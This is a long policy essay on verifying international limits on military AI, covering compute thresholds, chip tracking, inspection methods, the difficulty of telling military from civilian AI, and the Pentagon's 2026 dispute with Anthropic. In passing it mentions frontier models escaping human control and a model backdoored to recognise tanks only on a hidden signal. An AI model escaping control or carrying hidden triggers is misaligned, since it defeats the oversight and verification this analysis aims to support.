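A rival can't see how a drone chooses its targets, but it may be able to see the data centre where the drone's software was trained. Some researchers would therefore limit the training of large models instead of the uses of AI. A state would have to declare every training run above a certain size, or refrain from it. The same threshold would apply to armies, universities and companies that sell chatbots.

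A rule on computing power is attractive because nobody has to sort military AI from civilian AI. An inspector at the crop-mapping company would check how many operations its chips had performed, and would not need to know whether its customers were farmers or artillery units. The rule has to cover military data centres too, because exempting them would give each state a legal place for the runs it had promised not to carry out.

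Most people who work on these proposals worry that future frontier models might cause catastrophes, for example by helping terrorists make weapons or by escaping human control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. A treaty governing computing power would restrain armies as a side effect, to an extent that would depend on the threshold it set.

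### What a threshold would catch

Some legal rules already use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act does. An American executive order of 2023 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four name thresholds, which differ widely. The strictest, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Two others would allow runs of up to 10²⁷.

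The mutual-warning agreement Daley considers is milder because it would set no upper limit. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if they did not match.

If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 29,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That run would take 2.5×10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt each.

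| Operations | Example of a rule at this level | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty would monitor larger training runs | 290 | 3 | 3 kW |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty would ban larger amounts of further training on a finished model | 2,900 | 29 | 29 kW |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty would ban larger training runs | 29,000 | 290 | 290 kW |
| 10²⁵ | Two proposals would require a licence; another would impose a ban | 290,000 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
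| 10²⁶ | Former American reporting rule | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Two proposals would impose a ban | 29 million | 290,000 | 290 MW |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every facility in its sample above that threshold and none below it. Large centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is unusual for buildings of their size. But a centre with 1,000 chips has chillers like those of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

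A run of 10²⁶ operations on 29,000 chips would therefore be visible, at least as a large building whose purpose somebody would have to explain. Fine-tuning an existing model with 10²² operations would take an army only about 290 chip-days, so the container of 100 chips could do it in about three days. The crop-recognition model is small, so adapting it would probably take far less.

Compute thresholds would leave a serious gap if used to limit military AI. They could slow the supply of new frontier models for armies to adapt, but they would not affect the capable models that anyone can already download. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list limits on military frontier models among the rules that states might want to verify, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

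The threshold would also become less useful with time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and a lower threshold is harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold could hold indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. Daley adds that some models now gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

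### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips and rely less on searching for secret data centres, partly because it is becoming easier to split one training run across several centres. Chips are also easier to track than most goods because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

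Owners would register their chips. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check the identity of a random sample and leave cameras to make sure that nobody moved the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up a register and begin inspections within a year if they really wanted to. Chips could also report their locations by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world. That is at least two years away, mainly because a determined state could probably extract the secret keys that identify today's chips.

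Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million untraced. A million chips in one place could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days, but they would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide. A concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is a more realistic worry, and Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule one out. The same run would take 29 days with 100,000 chips and 290 days with 10,000.

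Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make this task easier in one way, by keeping chips in fewer countries so that fewer governments have to join an agreement. But the controls also create a stock of smuggled chips, perhaps around a million in China if SemiAnalysis is right, whose owners have a strong reason to keep them off a register. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for these chips. Baker and colleagues see a possible trade, because if the United States could verify how Chinese buyers used American chips, it might no longer need to ban sales to the whole country.

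Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would use their own intelligence agencies, as well as registers, to check on each other. The draft borrows from the 1972 treaty on missile defences a promise not to interfere with the other side's "national technical means", which include satellites and signals interception.

Staff are another source of evidence. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Fine-tuning needs far fewer people, so an army could choose a few it trusted.

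### Checking what the chips did

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it has been used for. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst, so doing the other three well is little help.

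For a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat more than 20 verification methods. They grouped the most promising methods into six "layers". In principle, each layer could cover all four tasks by itself, so the agreement could survive if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
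|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips produce signed records of their work | A capable state could probably defeat today's features |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors estimate total work from measurements such as power use | Estimates are imprecise |
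| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could begin using the last three fairly soon, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the first three until engineers have done much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart list 37 mechanisms, with rough estimates of how soon each might be ready, and also conclude that most need years of work. They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often make up for missing technology. Both studies are surveys of ideas and expert opinion, and nobody has tried a complete system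 against a state that was trying to cheat.

A central method in both is to repeat part of the declared work. A company saves copies of its model during training and records the code and data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick a few of these stretches of training at random and run them again on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If they get about the same weights, the company probably did what it declared. Inspectors need further tests to catch records invented to pass this check.

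The inspectors then add up the chip time. Suppose a data centre has 29,000 chips, which provide 2.9 million chip-days over 100 days, and the confirmed work accounts for 2.8 million of them. The remaining 100,000 chip-days are far too few for another run of 10²⁶ operations, but enough for about 345 fine-tuning runs of 10²² operations each.

Power meters could help check the total amount of computing, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much work an operator could hide from a meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. They found that with power readings alone, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the declared capacity. When they assumed that inspectors could also re-run declared work and impose other restrictions, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6 percent. That would make a frontier training run much easier to detect, but 6 percent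 of a data centre with 100,000 chips is still about 6,000 chip-days every day, enough for some twenty of the smaller runs.

Scher and Thiergart are especially interested in limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

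This might be one of the best options if governments needed an agreement quickly. But it would hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and a single group of 128 chips could still complete a run of 10²² operations in a little over two days.

Recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips would give inspectors more evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence for later checks. The method applies to chips that inspectors already know about and does not address how to find undeclared ones.

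### A limit for military AI alone

Limits on everyone's computing power are contentious because they could slow useful research, threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever enforces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes applying limits only to AI that armed forces develop, operate or use. Participating countries would monitor the computing used for such systems with tamper-resistant equipment, and civilian developers could carry on as before.

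The paper offers this as a subject for research and suggests no threshold. The idea rests on a hypothesis that more computing power increases particular dangers more predictably in military AI than in AI generally. Experiments could test this by measuring how abilities such as tactical planning improve with computing power. The results might well differ between uses, since a drone that recognises vehicles needs much less computing power than a program that plans a campaign.

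Even if the hypothesis is right, the parties would have to decide how to count a commercial model that an army has adapted. If the count included the original training, many frontier models the Pentagon buys would probably exceed any meaningful limit, and the rule would in effect ban armies from using them. If it included only the army's own fine-tuning, the computing power used would be too small to detect. A limit confined to military AI would also require inspectors to find out which work in a shared data centre was military, which is the problem a general limit was supposed to avoid. The paper acknowledges that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and that verification may be harder than for biological weapons.

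### What inspectors would learn

If a limit applies to everyone, inspectors do not have to decide whether work is civilian or military, but they may still see the work itself. Daley writes that a monitor checking that a run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Coe and Vaynman identified this trade-off, in which access that reassures one side endangers the other.

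One response is managed access, which lets the host control what inspectors see within agreed limits. Chemical-weapons inspectors already work this way. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a version for weapons such as drones. The owner divides a weapon's software and hardware into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. To check that a person controls the trigger, inspectors examine the firing system and trace where its commands come from. If any come from a quarantine zone, they assume an AI could have sent them.

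The same assumption would restrict how a government could use a data centre. If it closed a hall of 29,000 chips to inspectors because the chips did secret military work, the inspectors would have to treat all that chip time as unexplained. In 100 days, the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. To prove that it had kept to the limit, the government would have to switch the chips off or let someone examine their work.

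Experience with nuclear inspections is somewhat reassuring about confidentiality. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a lasting fear among states that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying it had handled a great deal of confidential information since 1970 without a substantiated case of disclosure. But an inspector at a nuclear plant sees few secrets unrelated to nuclear energy, while an AI company's code and weights are what a rival would most want.

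Some chip features might let inspectors check AI work without seeing it. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and it can hold a secret key for signing a record of the code and data that produced a model, called an attestation. Another feature, confidential computing, keeps the model and data encrypted while an agreed program tests them, so inspectors receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot project with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

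Two rival states probably could not rely on security features built into chips. Baker and colleagues found several cases of individual researchers with small budgets defeating the security features of leading companies. China would have to trust chips designed in the United States, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Some flaws cannot be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), present versions of confidential computing are better suited to limited checks on single chips than to attesting a whole frontier training run.

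A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could in principle use one to prove that a particular run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations while keeping its code, data and weights secret.

Such proofs are extremely slow for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that proving a single query to a model with billions of weights takes hundreds of seconds, and a training run involves vastly more computation than one query. They propose a faster method that checks a small random sample of the calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes theoretical limits on how quickly anyone can check certain kinds of computation, even when the data need not stay private. A proof about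 a declared run also does not show what the other chips in the building were doing.

For now, the most practical option may be a small cluster of trusted computers on which inspectors re-run declared work. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the host would control everything that left the room, perhaps allowing only a pass or fail result. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks that remain.

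### Better monitoring and more suspicion

Daley's worry about better monitoring, which the sceptics share, applies even to reports this short. A long series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A pattern of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with electricity use, satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data until it has better AI to analyse them, so the host has to worry about future methods as well as present ones.

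Daley's remedy is "filterability". The parties would design monitoring so that evidence of compliance is technically separate from everything else, and so that the host could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Before signing, they would test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement with a state as the adversary. Filtering also could not restrain the intelligence agencies on which the draft treaty relies, because they gather information outside the agreed channels.

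The parties would also have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but each was also an opportunity to spy. The two governments could not determine scientifically how many inspections were enough, so they were making political judgements about risk. They also disagreed about how inspections should work and what the treaty should say.

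Opponents of the ban could always point to a way of cheating, such as muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but people disagreed about how practical it was and what other traces it would leave. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue similarly, treating every conceivable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. To make this harder, Daley would have experts from both sides agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, and publish the results with their margins of error.

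The test-ban dispute is good evidence that technical standards for verification are partly political, but weaker evidence that better monitoring makes agreement harder. A better seismometer would have helped identify explosions while revealing little about a country's other secrets, and might have brought the two numbers closer together. This suggests the kind of monitoring matters more than how powerful it is. Counting chips, or checking the cables between them, exposes much less than reading the logs of what the chips did.

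The negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so the treaty signed later in 1963 banned tests everywhere else, and underground testing continued. A compute agreement could make a similar compromise by covering very large training runs but not fine-tuning. Each side would get some warning of the other's next frontier model, but both armies could still adapt the models they already had.

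## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

Most proposals for restraining military AI, other than limits on everyone's computing power, depend on distinguishing it from civilian AI. US officials who license chips for civilian buyers in China and the experts in Geneva who write rules for autonomous weapons both assume that someone can tell the two apart, at least at some stage, though sceptics doubt this.

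Vaynman and Volpe gave each technology one overall score for distinguishability. Hickey argues that for large general-purpose models, distinguishability changes between the first chip and the finished weapon, and rates each stage separately: "very low" for algorithms, "low" for data, "low/medium" for computing power, "medium" for a system's software and "high" for its hardware. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Drawing on Volpe's 2019 work on dual-use technology, Hickey adds that a government has to know whether something is military before it can ask whether the owner means to attack or defend.

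A sign of military use can fail because an army can hide it or because civilian AI shows it too. The overlap with civilian AI is a problem even for honest governments, because a country that uses AI to forecast its harvest must be able to show this with evidence an army couldn't fake.

### Chips and data centres

Outsiders can sometimes learn who bought which chips from customs data, licences and purchasing records. Hickey expected in 2024 that the type of chip would help somewhat to tell military AI from civilian AI, because armed forces in the field care more about durability, security and reliability than about speed, and would mostly use older designs. This may still be true of missiles, but it isn't true of research. In May 2025, according to CSET, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which also train chatbots, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (roughly,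 how things look to radar and heat sensors). It also isn't true of Ukraine's drones, which run on cheap commercial chips.

The main remaining evidence of whether AI is military or civilian is the buyer, which is often ambiguous. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, lists restricted American-designed hardware that appears in Chinese purchasing documents from July 2025 to January 2026. One contract covered fast Nvidia networking equipment for a hospital's AI platform at Peking University's health science centre. The stated purpose was medical AI, but C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. Both may be true and unrelated, and the equipment itself would not show whether it was later used to process X-rays or radar images.

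Satellites can show how large a data centre is. Hickey thinks its power use, water use and heat output might also reveal whether it trains large models or mainly answers users' questions, but they don't reveal who the users are. Isolation is a better sign of military use. Armed forces keep secret work on networks with no internet connection, which need their own machines, guards and staff with security clearance, and a data centre inside a military base is hard to pass off as civilian. But armies can also rent computing power. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, enough to run about 1,100 processor cores for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Satellite images would probably show no change at the supplier's building.

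Isolation also shows only who uses a model, not what they use it for. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice in which the PLA sought to run DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen locally to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. A clinical assistant running in a military data centre belongs to the armed forces, but few treaties would aim to limit it.

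### Weights and fine-tuned models

An inspector might learn very little from a copy of a model's weights. Airbnb told American congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with Qwen and DeepSeek, IANS reports. An inspector who found the original Qwen weights on a server could not tell from them which of these jobs they were for. Inspectors may even struggle to establish which model a product contains, because anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers such derivatives far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

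Hickey points out that the small dataset used for fine-tuning reveals more about the owner than the huge general one used before it. Labelled images of missile launchers would be out of place at a crop-mapping company. Sonar recordings of submarines would be even more so, because hardly anyone outside the armed forces has them. Probasco and colleagues found numerous PLA requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, so the PLA is clearly interested in this kind of work.

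However, an army could delete the data after training. An inspector would then have to test the model, perhaps by checking whether it recognises tanks much better than the original model does. This should work fairly well for a narrow image model, unless its makers had trained it to recognise tanks only when a picture contained a hidden signal. It would work badly for a large general model, which may recognise tanks without any special training. Journalists and human rights researchers also look for tanks in satellite pictures, so even a clear result would not prove a violation, though it would be a reason to ask questions.

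Language models used for military planning leave the least evidence of military use. Staff officers can give an ordinary commercial model their maps, orders and supply tables along with each question, without changing its weights. Some of the tasks also resemble civilian work. Probasco and colleagues describe PLA requests for software that uses news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. An insurer or a shipping company might want similar software.

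### Complete systems and their use

Military AI is easier to identify once it is part of a weapon. A drone with a warhead has a fuse and a circuit to set it off, and software that aims a gun has to send coordinates in a form that the gun's computer accepts. Hardware also limits what a system can do, which can reassure a rival. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defence system in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles and was plausibly there to stop Iranian ones. Hickey worries that general models will weaken such signals, since a model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict that of a long-range one. However, the interceptor would still have to fly far enough to hit the long-range missile.

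Small drones are hard to classify as military or civilian. Hickey notes that a drone's software differs from an office assistant's because it has to navigate through space and respond quickly on a light chip. But a delivery drone needs the same abilities as a military one, and it also carries a mechanism for dropping a load.

In an image-analysis or planning system, an inspector would have to look for connections to other computers, since there is no warhead to find. Mittelsteadt reports that many experts assume the inspector would need full access to the system's software to establish what its AI controls.

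Outsiders may also be able to identify military AI by how it is tested. An army has to fly a drone swarm before trusting it, preferably against realistic targets and radio jamming, on a range that satellites can watch, but it can test a planning model in a closed room. Hickey observes that developers often test civilian models openly while armed forces usually test theirs in secret. However, secrecy is weak evidence of military use, because AI companies are also secretive about models they haven't released.

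A system used on a battlefield is clearly military, but it can be unclear how much of the work AI did. Soldiers can take apart a crashed drone and examine its chips and perhaps its software, but a plan drafted by a language model looks like any other plan. The most reliable signs of military AI also appear close to the fighting, when there is least time to respond. This is a problem for verification. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who considered verification effective if it caught a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

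### The models and the organisations around them

The case that military AI can't be told apart from civilian AI has become stronger since 2024. Hickey proposed a rough measure, the percentage improvement in military capabilities that results from each one percent improvement in civilian models. A ratio close to one would mean that almost all civilian progress carries over to military capabilities. Hickey thought the ratio was low at the time, because the models were unreliable and armed forces had hardly begun to use them. The Pentagon has since begun to use commercial models even for classified work. The ratio is hard to measure, but it has surely risen for planning and office work. It has probably risen less for drones, whose small models depend more on battlefield data.

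The case that military AI can be told apart from civilian AI rests on the organisations that use the models. An army that relies on AI needs isolated networks, cleared staff, contracts, training courses and doctrine, and it would struggle to hide all of them for long. According to IANS, one PLA request for comments required four families of commercial models to work entirely on an internal military network. Meetings can also be detected. Two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, an AI developer, several times. The committees inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a line of communication to Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

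Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the PLA newspaper's long-standing promise about commanders may no longer hold. Such statements of doctrine are evidence of what military leaders want their officers, and perhaps foreigners, to believe, but weak evidence of how a particular command system works.

All these traces show more reliably that an army uses a model than what it uses the model for. This is a serious weakness because most proposed limits on military AI concern particular uses.

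### Are the records disappearing?

Purchasing records are among the most useful traces, and China could remove them. The requests from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, but the PLA still publishes others. Besides the January 2026 request for servers, CSET's researchers mention hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* describes research that used public notices from the military procurement network to identify at least 21 penalties against suppliers between 2021 and 2026, although the PLA also keeps a private warning list. AsiaOne's *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026) reports that the PLA used its procurement portal in August 2026 to ask the public for tips about purchasing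 violations in its Rocket Force.

The appeal for tips suggests why the portal has survived. When the PLA launched a procurement website in 2005, its stated aims were "integrity, fairness and openness", and an officer said it would reduce corruption (Lewis, 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). Corruption is still a problem, and War on the Rocks describes a recent call by General Zhang Youxia for a more transparent procurement system. The PLA therefore has to weigh secrecy against its need to monitor its own buyers and its wish to reach new suppliers.

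It is less certain whether the PLA still publishes award notices, which name the winners. The set that McFaul and colleagues collected ends in December 2024, and the later military records that IANS and CSET describe are requests, which show what a unit wanted but not which civilian company supplied it. Partial secrecy could mislead outsiders more than complete secrecy. If the PLA removes the most sensitive notices first, the remaining ones will make its use of AI look more harmless than it is. American studies of the notices may hasten their removal by showing the PLA how much the notices reveal.

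### Three ways to draft a limit

Treaty drafters have to turn these uncertain indicators into a definition. They can list the items to limit, judge an item by its purpose, or set a capability threshold.

Lists are the easiest to apply, but they depend on the wording of each entry. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list, partly because governments might use it to abuse human rights. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) recounts critics' objection that such a broad definition could also cover tools that security researchers use to find flaws so they can be fixed. An entry for "software that recognises military vehicles" would likewise cover the journalists' software, yet it would miss a general model whose maker never advertised that it can recognise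 vehicles.

A test of purpose would not cover the crop-recognition model until an army adapted it, and would then cover it whatever its original purpose. In theory, this test would classify every system correctly, but applying it requires proof of intent and agreement about which purposes are military. States disagree about the latter, and the UN's disarmament research institute notes that some count only battlefield engagements as military functions (UNIDIR, 2025). By that standard, a language model that plans supply convoys would not count as military. A suspicious government might make the opposite mistake and treat the Peking University hospital's equipment as military because of the university's connections.

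Capability thresholds work best when engineers can measure the capability. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among most of the main missile makers, restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An expert can estimate both figures from the missile's size and engine, though the rule inevitably covers some rockets that could launch satellites. Thresholds for software have been less successful. In the late 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, and 40 bits was too short to protect ordinary online business.

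A capability threshold for AI could easily cover the wrong models. The Ploughshares Monitor describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. A test of dangerous knowledge would flag that model but miss a small program in a drone that can only find trucks. The result would also depend on how hard the testers tried, and further fine-tuning could make it out of date.

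Drones are probably best suited to a list or threshold that applies to their hardware. Hickey also thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models, and gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count missiles, check serial numbers and watch the destruction of banned ones without having to judge anyone's intentions.

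Image-analysis and planning systems have no such hardware, so rules for them must be based on purpose, and rules of that kind are the hardest to check. Persi Paoli and colleagues place military decision support in a grey zone between autonomous weapons and civilian AI that armed forces use for transport or logistics. In the short term, they expect more from voluntary standards and information exchanges than from a treaty.

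### Why a good test gives mostly false alarms

Whichever definition the parties choose, they need a way to decide which activities to examine more closely. Because military work is rare compared with civilian work, even an accurate test can flag more civilian activities than military ones.

In this invented example, a country's data centres run 1,000 large AI workloads, of which 20 are military. A test based on purchasing records, network isolation and staff movements flags 90 percent of the military workloads and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones.

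| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 49 are false. The test rarely flags a civilian workload, but there are so many civilian workloads that false alarms outnumber true ones. If only two of the 1,000 workloads were military, there would be about 50 false alarms and about two true ones.

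This matters for challenge inspections, in which one party demands to visit a place where it suspects the other of cheating. Inspectors who checked all 67 flagged workloads could find 18 of the 20 military ones, but they would also enter 49 civilian operations that might hold bank records or unreleased models. These visits would expose the host's secrets and damage the accuser's credibility. A government could also use the alarms as an excuse to spy.

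Using the test to choose sites would still be far better than choosing them at random. Suppose the agreement allows ten visits a year and inspectors always recognise a military workload when they see it. Ten random visits would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding any of the 20 military workloads. Ten visits chosen from the 67 alarms would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, although about seven of the ten would be to civilian operations.

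A state that cheated more cautiously, by running only one forbidden workload, would be harder to catch. The test would raise about 51 alarms, and ten visits would have roughly an 18 percent chance of finding the workload. In the earlier invented example for Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring the slower weapon required inspectors to detect 11 percent of efforts to build it, and deterring the faster one required 33 percent. If each period in that example lasted a year, these visits would deter only the slower weapon.

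A second check before each visit could reduce the number of mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 16 military workloads and two or three civilian ones would fail both. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, government experts who reviewed 21 possible ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in a 1993 report also thought that combining measures could help to separate banned activities from permitted ones. But the errors in two tests of AI may well be related. For example, a police force's drone-tracking system could have an isolated network, security-cleared staff and suspicious training data, and these same features could make it fail both tests.

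Without a treaty, a government has no inspectors to identify its false alarms. It can ignore all 67 workloads or treat them all as military, and a government that fears its rival will probably do the latter. It could then blacklist some of the 49 civilian operators.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A trial could replace much of the guesswork about whether examiners can tell military AI from civilian AI. Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which governments would examine each other's models through structured tests, perhaps starting with allies. The name comes from an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Two allies could use such an arrangement to run the trial. They would mix real civilian and military workloads, including drone software, satellite-image models and planning assistants, without telling the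 examiners which were which. The examiners would start with satellite pictures and purchasing records, then receive the weights, the fine-tuning data and finally details of the connections to other systems. Another team would try to disguise the military workloads.

The results would show the detection rate and false-alarm rate at each level, and the resources needed for the disguise. If disguise took few resources, or if the examiners did no better than chance until they saw the code and data, the sceptics would be right about inspections. If outside evidence alone could catch 90 percent of the military work with a false-alarm rate below about 2 percent, around half the alarms in the invented example would be genuine, and challenge inspections would be much easier to defend.

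The governments would also have to reveal roughly what share of their large workloads is military, since the same test can be useful or nearly useless depending on that share. They would also need to measure how long their engineers take to turn a civilian system into a military one, because even a perfect test is of little use if the army can convert the system soon afterwards.

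## Can governments commit the companies they depend on?

Even if inspectors could reliably tell military AI from civilian AI, a treaty would bind only the governments that joined it, but private companies train most of the leading models and own most of the chips. A government that joined would have to make these companies declare their large training runs, keep records that someone could check, and avoid whatever the treaty banned.

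In most industries, governments commit companies through ordinary regulation. The legislature passes a law, an agency collects reports, and a firm that lies pays a fine. This is harder when the firm also supplies the armed forces, because the government is both a party to the treaty that wants the firm to respect the limits and a customer that wants the best model quickly and with few conditions. Suppose the vehicle-finding version of the crop model guides half of an army's drones, and the company that makes it breaks a limit on training. Suspending the company's licence could ground the drones. A rival state would expect the government to overlook the violation, and might suspect that the government had requested it.

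A government can acquire a new military capability from one willing firm, but it can keep a promise of restraint only if every firm complies.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented test of the US government's power over an AI supplier, although the government was trying to remove limits rather than impose them.

### How the dispute began

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By January 2026 the company let them use Claude in ways it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

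In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to drop its own list of restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or treat it as indispensable and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry.

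Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

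The government did not defend the full scope of Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### What each side wanted

The Pentagon's first argument was that decisions about military operations belong to officials appointed by an elected president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argued that a supplier cannot become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

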